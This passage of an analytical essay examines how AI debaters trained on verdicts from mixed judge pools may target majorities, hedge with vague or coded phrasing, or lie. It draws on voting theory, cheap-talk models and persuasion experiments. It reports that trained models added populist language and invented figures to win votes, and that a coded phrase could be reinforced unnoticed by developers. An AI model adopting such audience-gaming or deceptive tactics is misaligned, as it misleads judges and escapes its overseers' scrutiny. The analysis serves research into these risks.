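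The effect on a pool depends on when the developer draws the judge. If one judge scores all the speeches in a group, liberty judges in the table get a weight of $0.6\times\sqrt{0.0475}\approx0.131$ and fairness judges get a nearly equal $0.3\times0.5=0.150$. If the developer draws a new judge for every speech, GRPO divides all the verdicts in the group by the same number and fairness judges keep their 2.6-fold advantage. So this detail of the training code can affect how strongly a debater targets persuadable judges, even if the pool stays the same.

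With one judge per group, the model also learns nothing from many groups. If it writes eight speeches and wins each with probability 0.95, it wins all eight about 66% of the time, and all the speeches then get the same score. At a win rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all wins or all losses. Across the pool in the table, about 53% of the groups with both a win and a loss would come from fairness judges, who make up only 30% of the pool.

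### Median voters and swing voters

Political scientists have long studied the same problem with candidates in place of debaters. The best-known result is the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black derived in 1948. It assumes that the options lie along one line and that every voter has a favourite point on it. Voters like options less the further they are from that point. The favourite point of the median voter, who has half the voters on each side, then beats any other option in a two-way vote.

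Speeches on the car ban might fall along a line from freedom through fairness to tradition. In a pool of 45% liberty judges, 35% fairness judges and 20% traditionalists, the median judge values fairness. A fairness speech would beat the freedom speech 55 to 45, because the traditionalists would also prefer it. If liberty judges were in the middle of the line, the freedom speech would win. A group with more than half of the judges contains the median judge wherever it is on the line. The theorem therefore supports targeting an outright majority, but not always the largest of several minorities.

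The comparison fits best when judges choose between two speeches for the same side. Two debaters on opposite sides can't both move to the median speech, and liberty, fairness and tradition may not lie on a single line. With several dimensions, there is often no option that beats every other. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, give an example in which two parties promise to move money between voters who have no loyalty to either. Neither party has a safe position, because whatever one offers, the other can offer one voter slightly less, share the difference among the rest and win every vote but one.

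Lindbeck and Weibull avoid this problem by making votes uncertain. In their model, voters care about their own income and about other things, such as ideology or the candidates' personalities. The parties know how much each voter values money but can only estimate the rest. If parties $A$ and $B$ promise a voter incomes of $c_A$ and $c_B$, the voter chooses $A$ with probability

$$F\big(v(c_A)-v(c_B)\big),$$

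where $v$ is the value of income to the voter and $F$ describes the parties' uncertainty about the voter's other preferences. Each party chooses its promises to maximise its expected lead in votes.

If an equilibrium exists, both parties make the same promises, and the average of

$$v'(c)\,f(0)$$

is the same in every group. Here $v'(c)$ is the value of a little more income, and $f$, the slope of $F$, measures how much a small advantage changes the chance of a vote. When voters value income in the same way, the parties give more to groups with weak loyalties, whose members are often called swing voters. If poor voters lean towards one party and rich voters towards the other, middle-income voters can end up with the highest incomes of all. When $F$ is the logistic curve, its slope equals $F(1-F)$, exactly the weight in the table of judges.

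In the model of a party handing out money, group size cancels out because giving every member 100 dollars costs twice as much if the group is twice as large. An argument takes the same number of words however many judges it suits, so the share $p_i$ stays in the debater's calculation, and a debater has more reason than the party to favour a large group.

Lindbeck and Weibull also considered voters who abstain when the parties seem nearly equal. The parties then favour people who are unsure whether to vote. The debate equivalent is a judge who may declare a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, the most valuable judges are those close to switching between a draw and a verdict.

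Their main result assumes that parties want as many votes as possible, which corresponds to a debater scored by one randomly drawn judge. If the parties care only about their chance of winning a majority and one is more popular, both shift their promises towards that party's supporters. They do this because a single vote matters only if the others are tied, and a supporter of the popular party is more likely to be in that position, since the remaining voters are more evenly divided without them.

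In *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics*, Dixit and Londregan (1994) add the possibility that a party serves some groups better than others. If both parties deliver benefits equally well to everyone, they court the groups most responsive to those benefits, as in the swing-voter model. If each party is better at delivering benefits to its own supporters, it may favour them instead, which is known as machine politics. Sometimes a party still does best by taxing its loyal supporters to win over others.

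A debater can have a similar advantage with one type of judge. Its earlier training may have given it much more practice with arguments about liberty than with arguments about tradition. Let $e_i$ be how far a given change in its writing moves judges of type $i$. The effect on expected wins is then proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i\,w_i(1-w_i)\,e_i.$$

Some of the $e_i$ may be negative, since a passage that pleases one type can annoy another. In the earlier table, liberty judges become the better target again if the debater can move them more than 2.6 times as far as fairness judges for the same effort. A debater can therefore keep targeting a majority that is already friendly, but only if it can persuade that majority much more easily than it can persuade other judges.

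### Training on a simulated electorate

The election task in El and Zou's experiment gives some idea of what happens when a model trains on the preferences of a mixed audience. The Qwen and Llama models wrote campaign speeches from short biographies of 1,024 candidates for the US Congress, with instructions to be compelling but faithful to the biographies. GPT-4o-mini played the twenty personas, which came from a dataset of character descriptions. El and Zou print two examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

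El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned from the preferred speeches and from the reasoning it wrote before them. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each persona thought of the speeches. They tested both versions on another 1,024 candidates and used GPT-4o to check the speeches for problems.

| Model | Vote share against the untrained model | Speeches with populist language | Speeches with added figures |
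| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

The check for populism looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions promised to fight an assault on it by the "radical progressive left". The last column, which El and Zou call disinformation, counts speeches with numbers that don't appear in the biography, whether or not those numbers are true.

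These changes are modest. If we treat each set of 1,024 speeches as an independent sample, none of the rises in populism or added figures exceeds two standard errors, although all eight go in the same direction. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it was by pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. The Qwen model with those increases gained 2.4 percentage points in vote share.

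The results combine all the personas, so the populist speeches might have won over the largest group or appealed a little to nearly everyone. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, populist language again rose, by 19.3% relative to the untrained models, and election disinformation was unchanged. El and Zou suggest that populist language may appeal across demographic groups, which would make it closer to an argument that works on many kinds of judges than to one aimed at the majority.

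The social media task shows that competition for an audience doesn't always lead a model to invent more figures. Qwen added figures to 1.7% of its posts before training and to 4.0% or 4.8% afterwards, depending on the method. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.5% with text feedback, although both trained versions won more likes than the untrained model. The two models' rates were closer together after training, perhaps because the audience liked some figures but not too many, though with only two models this is a guess.

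El and Zou tested the product descriptions on people, but not the campaign speeches. They showed participants 49 pairs of descriptions, and 38 participants passed the attention checks. The trained model, Llama with text feedback, won 56.2% of the comparisons, almost the same as its 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou calculated their p-value of 0.00016 as if all 925 choices were independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so it overstates the certainty.

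The experiment set up favourable conditions for majority targeting but didn't test for it. If eleven of the twenty personas had always agreed, they would have chosen every speech used in training, and the other nine would have had no influence. El and Zou never trained a model on one persona for comparison, and they tried two audiences without varying the share of any group within them. The competing messages also included no rebuttals of each other, whereas a debate opponent could point out that a figure was invented. A direct test would train debaters on pools that differ only in the shares of two known judge types, then measure their win rates with each type separately.

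### Chatbot leaderboards

Developers of commercial chatbots have been optimising for anonymous judges for years. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. Developers don't know who will vote, but they care about the ranking because customers and the press follow it.

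In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

Testing many versions can reveal which style voters like, but the highest score also depends partly on luck. If all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard errors above their true level on average. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the public could use the version on the leaderboard. This became controversial in April 2025, when Meta's high-ranking entry turned out to be an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation.

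Developers could also learn about the voters from the contest data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the kinds of questions people ask on the site, so it doesn't measure how well the model learned the voters' tastes.

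A preference for longer answers is one of those tastes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the common sources of error in human feedback, because longer answers look more helpful, and recommends controlling for length when comparing answers. It also notes that some users find a detailed answer too wordy. A model that writes at length might therefore be serving a majority who want detail or exploiting a bias that most voters share, and its overall win rate would look the same in both cases.

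On the leaderboard, unlike in a debate with a hidden judge, the voter writes the prompt. Someone who asks for help with a proof in graduate-level algebra reveals a good deal about what they will consider a good answer, and the model can adapt to it. A chatbot can therefore rise in the rankings by answering different kinds of voters differently, without having to cater only to the largest group.

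## When does it pay to hedge between groups of judges?

In the pool of 45% liberty judges, 35% fairness judges and 20% traditionalists, the hedged argument almost ties for the most wins, and with slightly fewer traditionalists it would win the most. The debater for the car ban could hedge in several ways. It could include a passage for each group: one on the freedom to walk and cycle, one on people who can't afford a car and one on the old market square. It could use a vague phrase, such as "give the centre back to its people", and let each judge interpret it. Or it could use a coded phrase that traditionalists recognise and other judges overlook.

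No published study seems to have measured how often AI debaters hedge, or whether hedging wins them more debates. The evidence comes from experiments on readers and voters, economic theory, and the habits of human advocates.

### A passage for every group

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca described stacking in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). They call an audience composite when its members differ in character, loyalties and functions, as in a parliament, and say a speaker needs several arguments to win over its different parts. Even one listener can be a composite audience, because a person belongs to several groups at once. Their example is Tristram Shandy's father, who argues with his wife as a Christian, a heathen, a husband, a father and a patriot in turn. Similarly, a fairness judge who is fond of the old market might respond to two of the debater's three passages, so stacking may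 work better than it would if each judge were a pure type.

Whether stacking one passage for each group wins more debates depends on how much a second or third passage on the same theme would add. Suppose the debater has room for three passages, and judges who hear nothing about their own value side with it 40% of the time. One passage on that value raises the figure to 60%, two raise it to 68% and three to 70%. In the 45/35/20 pool, three passages about freedom win $0.45\times70\%+0.55\times40\%=53.5\%$ of debates, while one passage for each group wins 60%. But some arguments need more space to become convincing. If one passage raises the win rate only to 44%, two to 55% and three to 70%, three passages about freedom still win 53.5% of debates, while one passage for each group wins only 44%.

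This arithmetic assumes that a passage meant for one group does no harm with the others. Psychologists call this pattern adding, because each argument counts separately. Under the alternative, averaging, readers respond to the typical strength of the arguments, so a weak one drags down a strong one. Let $S$ be an argument's strength for judges whose value it matches, $W$ its lower strength for everyone else, and $t_i$ the fraction of the speech meant for type $i$. The average strength of the speech across the pool is then

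$$W+(S-W)\sum_i p_i\,t_i.$$

The sum is 0.45 for a speech entirely about freedom and 0.33 for one split equally between the groups. It is always largest when the whole speech is aimed at the largest group. So if win rates rise in proportion to average strength, a debater facing judges who average should not stack.

In *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), Obermaier and Koch found both patterns in four experiments. Participants read a case for a local project or a medical check-up, then rated their attitude to the project or check-up from 1 to 5. Some read a single strong argument, and others read the same argument after three or four weaker ones.

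| Topic | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Cultural centre | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |

The strong argument for the health check was that it could detect heart disease early. Adding a free video about cholesterol made people less favourable, while adding advice on diet and similar benefits made them more favourable. Obermaier and Koch had meant the extra arguments for the cultural centre, such as a new window and repaired terrace tiles, to be weak. Participants rated them near the middle of the scale, so the explanation for the cultural centre result came afterwards, and the health check experiment then tested it. Each group had only 36 to 62 people.

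In a stacked speech, then, the freedom passage should help with a traditionalist who considers it a decent reason, even if it isn't their favourite. If it seems irrelevant to them, it should weaken the passage about the market.

Dilution is not a very reliable effect, though. *When Less is More* looked for it in legal reasoning and in arguments about AI regulation, and found signs of it in one study but failed to replicate them in the next. In a third study, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against people's initial position. An article from the Rotman School of Management describes a mock trial in which participants thought the defendant guiltier as the number of prosecution arguments rose from one to four to seven. It also describes an experiment in which students with little stake in a campus policy were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments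 were weak. A judge who isn't paying much attention might therefore reward a long list of weak arguments.

People who write arguments seem to expect readers to add up the strengths of the reasons they are given. *“Top 10” reasons* reports that persuaders included mildly good reasons alongside strong ones, although their readers were more convinced by the strong ones alone. A language model that learned to argue from human writing may start with the same habit, and training on verdicts would correct it only if its judges average the strengths of the reasons instead of adding them.

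Stacking has another drawback when a passage openly appeals to a group. In *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011), a candidate appealed to a randomly chosen group, such as the middle class, religious conservatives or Latinos. The published article, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), reports that voters rarely preferred such appeals to general ones, and that voters outside the group penalised the candidate enough to cancel the gains. In a stacked speech, most passages address groups that any given judge doesn't belong to. The debater would therefore do better to praise the old market than to announce that traditionalists will love the plan.

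### Letting each judge fill in the meaning

A vague phrase takes up little room and doesn't openly favour anyone. The standard theory of when it wins comes from Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, who treated a vague candidate as a lottery over positions. If $u(a)$ is a voter's satisfaction with position $a$, and $f(a)$ describes how likely the candidate is to take it, the vague candidate is worth

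$$\int u(a)\,f(a)\,da$$

to that voter, who compares this with the value of a rival's known position.

Suppose half the judges want a car ban lasting 8 hours a day and the other half want 16 hours. The debater can propose 12 hours, or a ban "for part of the day" that judges take to mean 8 or 16 hours with equal probability. The 12-hour plan misses every judge's preference by 4 hours. The vague plan misses it by either 0 or 8. Which is better depends on how a judge's dissatisfaction grows with the size of the miss, $d$:

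| Dissatisfaction | 12 hours | "Part of the day" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $d^2$ | 16 | 32 |
| $d$ | 4 | 4 |
| $\sqrt{d}$ | 2 | 1.4 |

Judges in the top row are risk-averse. They mind a large miss much more than a small one, so they prefer the clear compromise. Judges in the bottom row are almost as unhappy with a near miss as with a big one, so they gamble on getting exactly what they want. A judge who wanted 12 hours would prefer the clear proposal whatever the curve. In this theory, vagueness therefore helps a debater when the pool is divided between two camps that both dislike compromise.

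Vagueness can also work if judges overestimate the chance that the debater shares their view. In the middle row, a judge who puts that chance at 60% expects the vague plan to miss by only 3.2 hours, and so prefers it.

Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested these ideas on 1,001 American adults. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. They then chose between a candidate at one point on the scale and a candidate whose position covered three neighbouring points. Half of the respondents saw candidates labelled Democrat and Republican, and the others saw candidates identified only by letters. When the precise candidate and the middle of the vague candidate's range were equally far from the respondent, 48% of those who saw no party labels chose the vague candidate,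 compared with 56% of those who saw labels.

The 48% combines two different results. When respondents stood between the two candidates, 64% chose the vague one. When the precise candidate stood in the middle of the vague one's range, so that the two differed only in clarity, 32% chose the vague one. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that respondents, having no other information, may have read the description of the vague candidate as a criticism.

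They also showed the same people pairs in which both candidates were precise, then replaced one precise position with a range centred on it. Without party labels, the change gained the candidate 0.8 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With labels, it gained 5.3 points among members of the candidate's own party and nothing among members of the other. People placed a vague candidate from their own party about a third of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the range, but weren't significantly pessimistic about the other party's candidates. Without labels, they were close to unbiased. A debater facing a hidden judge has no party label, so it probably won't benefit from this optimism unless judges already favour its side.

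Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, repeated the test on 1,593 German voters, using unnamed parties on an eleven-point left-right scale. When the positions were shown on a graphic, 49.5% chose a party whose position covered three points rather than a party at a single point. The split was also close to even in both kinds of tie, so the American figures of 64% and 32% may not generalize.

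When Tiemann described the parties in words instead, vague parties lost more votes. A party whose leaders had avoided taking positions during the campaign won only 25% of votes against a clear rival. A party with unresolved internal divisions won about 28%, and one whose proposals put it "somewhere at 3, 4, or 5" or "7, 8, or 9" won 40%. The stated range may have lost that party about 10 points, because the clear side was chosen at random and should have won about half the votes if clarity made no difference. Tiemann regards the range as harmless here too, because two clear parties had also split the vote about 60 to 40, but that split was between left and right.

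The descriptions mentioned evasion or infighting, so voters may have disliked the reason for the vagueness more than the vagueness itself. Tiemann acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two. The difference matters a lot for a debater, because "part of the day" sounds like a range of reasonable options until the opponent asks which hours, and then it can sound like evasion.

Studies of real politicians find less benefit from vagueness. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas tested the effect of Kamala Harris's unclear health-care position in the 2020 presidential primary. It gave her little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. *Candidates in the upcoming 2018 US House election* (2018), a London School of Economics blog post, advises candidates to take clear and consistent positions. However,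 this kind of survey evidence can exaggerate the harm from vagueness because voters learn more about candidates they already like, as Tomz and Van Houweling point out.

### Wording that only one group notices

A coded phrase doesn't seem vague to most judges, because they see nothing missing. Suppose a preservation society once campaigned in the city under the slogan "a square, not a car park". If a debater uses those words, traditionalist judges will be reminded of a cause they supported, while judges who care most about liberty or fairness will read an ordinary description.

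Let $p$ be the share of judges who belong to the intended group, $g$ the rise in the debater's win rate with them, $d$ the probability that any other judge recognises the code, and $c$ the fall in its win rate with those who do. The phrase raises expected wins if

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,d\,c.$$

Consider a case where 20% of judges are traditionalists, and a coded appeal to them gains 15 points with each traditionalist but loses 10 with each other judge who recognises it. The appeal helps on average as long as fewer than 37.5% of the other judges recognise it. When the intended group is smaller, the code has to be harder for outsiders to recognise, because there are more outsiders who might do so.

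People hear different things in the same political message. *White by Another Name?*, a set of four preregistered experiments with 4,307 participants, studied claims that American society is biased against Christians. Reading about such bias led White Christians, but not Black Christians, to perceive more bias against White people. White Christians also thought that a politician who was concerned about anti-Christian bias would be more willing to fight for White people. These results show that one group can pick up a second meaning that another group misses, but they don't show how many votes that meaning wins.

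A coded phrase would probably be harder to hide from AI judges. If a developer builds the pool by giving one model several sets of instructions, the liberty judge has read everything the traditionalist has and can recognise the same slogan, though the two might still differ in how much they care about it. With human judges, training could reinforce a coded phrase without anyone planning it, because the phrase only has to win a few extra debates. A developer reading the transcripts could miss it because, like most of the judges, they don't know the code.

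### Two listeners and one message

Hedging also affects whether judges can believe what a debater tells them. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker can make it without penalty and the listener can't verify it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies how a speaker's honesty changes when a second listener hears the same message. The speaker knows which of two facts is true, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two listeners' responses. A debater that doesn't know its judge has almost the same problem, because its expected wins are also a sum, taken over the judge types.

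Suppose the city will use the money from the car ban either to restore the market or to run free buses, and only the debater knows which. Traditionalists support the ban if the money goes to the market, and fairness judges support it if the money goes to buses. A debater that cares only about winning will always say the market if it knows the judge is a traditionalist, and always say buses if it knows the judge is a fairness judge. If it doesn't know which kind of judge it has, it will name whichever use the larger group prefers. In all three cases, the judge can't learn from the debater's claim where the money will go.

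Suppose the developer audits the debates and cancels half of the wins that rest on a false claim. The table gives the debater's gain in win rate from telling the truth instead of lying. The planners are judges who know the budget and side with the debater only when its claim is true. They are an addition to Farrell and Gibbons's model, in which no listener can check anything.

| Judge | Money goes to the market | Money goes to buses |
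| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditionalist, announced | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Fairness judge, announced | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Hidden: 60% traditionalists, 40% fairness judges | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Planner, announced | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Hidden: 80% traditionalists, 20% planners | +1.0 | −0.2 |

Judges can rely on the debater only if neither number in the row is negative. The debater lies to an announced traditionalist when the money goes to buses, and to an announced fairness judge when it goes to the market. Hiding which one is judging makes the debater honest in both situations, because a lie that wins over one group loses the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In this example, the developer would have to cancel only a third of the dishonest wins to keep the debater honest before the hidden judge, but all of them before an announced one.

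The last two rows show the opposite effect, subversion. The debater tells an announced planner the truth, but lies when the judge is probably a traditionalist. If planners made up at least a third of that pool, the debater would stay honest. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the candidate will read it.

The debater can also decline to say where the money will go. Suppose each type of judge would support the ban given an even chance that the money goes to its own cause. In the 60/40 pool, telling the truth wins 60% or 40% of debates, depending on which cause gets the money, while saying nothing wins all of them. Farrell and Gibbons give a similar example, in which a manager has one promotion to give and two candidates will both stay at the firm as long as neither knows who will get it. So vagueness can win even when the judges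 are perfectly rational, but it wins no debates if each type needs better than even odds to support the ban.

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students playing for money. One player saw the result of a coin toss and sent a message about it to one or two others, who then chose an action. In the game designed for mutual discipline, senders told the truth 43% of the time to one listener alone and 63% to the other alone, but 94% of the time to both together. In the game designed for subversion, truth-telling fell from 97% to 80% when the second listener was added. The theory predicts a larger drop, to 50%, because messages to both listeners should carry no information.

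The listeners adapted less well than the senders. In one game, a listener with good reason to distrust the sender in private should have trusted the public message, because the sender stood to lose more with the other listener by lying. Senders told the truth in 92% of these rounds, but that listener acted on the message only 17% of the time. Listeners seemed to consider mainly their own relationship with the sender, although they improved with practice. A judge who doesn't know about the rest of the pool could similarly disbelieve a debater that has good reason to be honest.

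The model's results also depend on there being only two possible facts. In that case, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately is always honest with both together. McLean (2008) found in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* that this can fail with three possible facts. Each listener can then learn something in private, even though no public message is credible.

### Mixed panels in debate and in court

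Human advocates often face several kinds of judge at once. At American school debate tournaments, a panel of three may include a parent with no training and two former competitors. Many judges publish their preferences online beforehand, so debaters usually know who is listening, but they have to give all three the same speech. Coaches commonly advise them to speak slowly and avoid jargon so that the parent can follow, and still to answer each point the opponents make, because experienced judges track which ones go unanswered. This advice is coaching lore, and its effect on win rates is uncertain. It does suggest another way to hedge, which is to choose arguments that will satisfy the experts and present them so that every judge can follow.

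Appellate lawyers in the United States face a closer version of the hidden-judge problem. A federal appeal normally goes to three judges drawn from a larger court. The Fourth Circuit doesn't reveal their names until the morning of the oral argument, and the Ninth Circuit publishes them about a week ahead. The lawyers have usually filed their written briefs by then, so they have to write for any panel the court might draw. In the Ninth Circuit, they still have time to adapt their oral arguments to the panel.

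Lawyers often hedge by arguing several grounds in one brief. A lawyer may argue that a contract was invalid and that, even if it was valid, the client didn't break it. The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure limit a main brief to 13,000 words, so each extra ground takes space from the others. But different grounds can persuade different judges. If one judge on a three-judge panel accepts only the first ground and another accepts only the second, the client still has two votes.

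## Which arguments persuade every kind of judge, and are they better?

A hopeful view of training against a hidden judge is that a debater trained on a varied pool should argue better than one that has learned the tastes of a single judge. A reason that works on everyone helps in every debate, while an appeal to one group's quirks helps only when that group judges, so training should favour reasons and evidence over such appeals.

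For training against a pool of judges to produce better arguments, some arguments must work about equally well on everyone, and do so because they are good. Political scientists have collected a lot of evidence about how similarly people respond to arguments. They know much less about whether the widely persuasive ones are more accurate.

Suppose that judges of type $i$, after hearing argument $x$, lean towards the debater by

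$$s_i(x)=a_i+b(x)+c_i(x),$$

where $a_i$ is their leaning beforehand, $b(x)$ is how far the argument moves judges in general, and $c_i(x)$ is any extra effect, positive or negative, on that type. If every $c_i(x)$ is zero, the argument with the largest $b(x)$ is best for every judge. The pool composition then makes no difference to what the debater learns, and knowing the judge is worth nothing. So the hopeful view depends on how large the $c_i(x)$ are for real people.

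### Do people respond to arguments in the same way?

Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* argues that persuasive information mostly moves people's views in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever they thought before. A driver and a cyclist who read the same study of road deaths may end up as far apart as they began, but both will have moved towards the study's conclusion. Coppock divided participants in 20 experiments by demographics, by prior attitudes and by combinations of the two, and found no group that moved the wrong way. This contradicts an older theory that evidence backfires with people who disagree with it. Most of the changes lasted at least ten days.

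Campaign advertising shows a similar pattern. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential election in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The effects were small whoever the sender was and whichever party the viewer supported. Their small size limits how much this result supports parallel persuasion, because an advertisement that barely persuades anyone can't persuade one group much more than another.

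Even if every argument moves every group in the same direction, the best argument for one group may not be the best for another. Suppose these three speeches for the car ban raise support by the following number of points in the 45/35/20 pool:

| Speech | Liberty | Fairness | Tradition | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom to walk | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Equal access | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
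| Ambulance times | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

None of the speeches lowers anyone's support, as Coppock would predict. A debater that doesn't know its judge does best with the speech about ambulance times. A debater that knew the judge would use that speech only with traditionalists, and would raise support by 3.8 points on average. Testing whether real audiences are like this requires comparing several messages across several groups, as research on political targeting does.

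### What targeting adds

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough comparison that used advertisements made by people. Microtargeting means choosing a message for each person from data about them. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or read basic information about a policy, either a US immigration bill or a universal basic income. A machine-learning model then estimated which advertisement worked best on whom. In a second phase, with more than 5,000 new participants, some saw the advertisement that had done best overall, others a random one, and others the one the model picked for them.

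Choosing each person's advertisement by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Adding up to three more attributes did not increase the benefit. The benefit differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

That 70% is an estimate of how much it helps to know the audience, so it is evidence against the idea that everyone finds the same message best, but not against the hopeful view as a whole. A debater who doesn't know the judge has to use the best overall message anyway. However, the best overall advertisement may have had a high average because one large group found it persuasive.

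Targeting loses most of its benefit when a language model writes the messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for individual participants while they took a survey. Each message was tailored to the participant's own attributes, such as age and party, tailored to attributes they didn't have, or not tailored at all. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read no persuasive message.

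| Issue | Own attributes | Wrong attributes | Not tailored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the difference between tailored and untailored messages was not statistically significant, and the tailored messages did significantly worse on China and NATO. They scored higher on digital privacy, but so did messages tailored to the wrong attributes, so the tailoring can't have been the reason. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to didn't help either.

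When the debater doesn't know which judge it will face, the column for wrong attributes may matter most. A speech aimed at the majority is mistailored for every judge outside it, and in this experiment mistailored messages moved people only half as far as untailored ones. With these averages, a targeted speech would persuade less than a general one, however large the majority.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons for this. The most persuasive case may depend on the issue and not on the reader. Or GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced each group to a stereotype that its members found off-putting. If GPT-4 misunderstood its readers, training could fix that, because a trained debater learns from the judges' verdicts and doesn't have to guess what a group will like.

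A much larger experiment included training of this sort. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They personalised the models in three ways: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on conversations that came with personal data about the participant, and training a reward model on such data to choose each reply. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 percentage points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

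This result may understate how much people differ. Participants wrote replies, so the model could learn what they cared about from the conversation, for example if they complained about rent. The 0.43 points measure only what the personal data added to that. A debater whose hidden judge stays silent has no replies to learn from.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a single general message, a tailored message and two kinds of conversation in studies of 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. All four moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring made no clear difference. But the studies could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more. If the general message moved people by 3 points and the tailored one by 4, the studies would probably have missed the difference, even though the tailored message's effect was a third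 larger.

Some experiments do find a benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality. In a simulation based on its results, matching led 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an advertisement as persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that such advertisements remained more persuasive even when a popup told readers about the targeting. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than general ones in one of two studies. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse in both.

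People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they donated. Training rewards a debater only for verdicts, so it would not reward an argument that seemed persuasive but didn't win the verdict.

*Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a message built for a whole mixed audience. A representative sample of British adults chose between pairs of climate messages whose framings and policies varied at random. The researchers scored each feature by how often people chose the messages that contained it, then combined the most popular features into one message. These scores resemble the Borda scores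 from earlier, because each is a feature's average success against random rivals. The combined message promised tax incentives and investment, and stressed energy security.

In a separate sample, the message raised support for net-zero policies from 42% to 52%. Messages assembled for each person beat it only among people who already favoured climate action. Sorace and colleagues also found that messages people were predicted to dislike reduced their support more than messages they were predicted to like increased it. A debater facing a hidden judge can't avoid using appeals that some judges dislike, so if this asymmetry holds for judges too, the broad message has a further advantage.

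### Moral reframing

The best evidence that groups need different reasons comes from moral reframing, or defending a policy with the values of the people who oppose it. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) report six studies of it with American liberals and conservatives. They first asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, while most wrote about fairness. Conservatives writing to liberals did no better.

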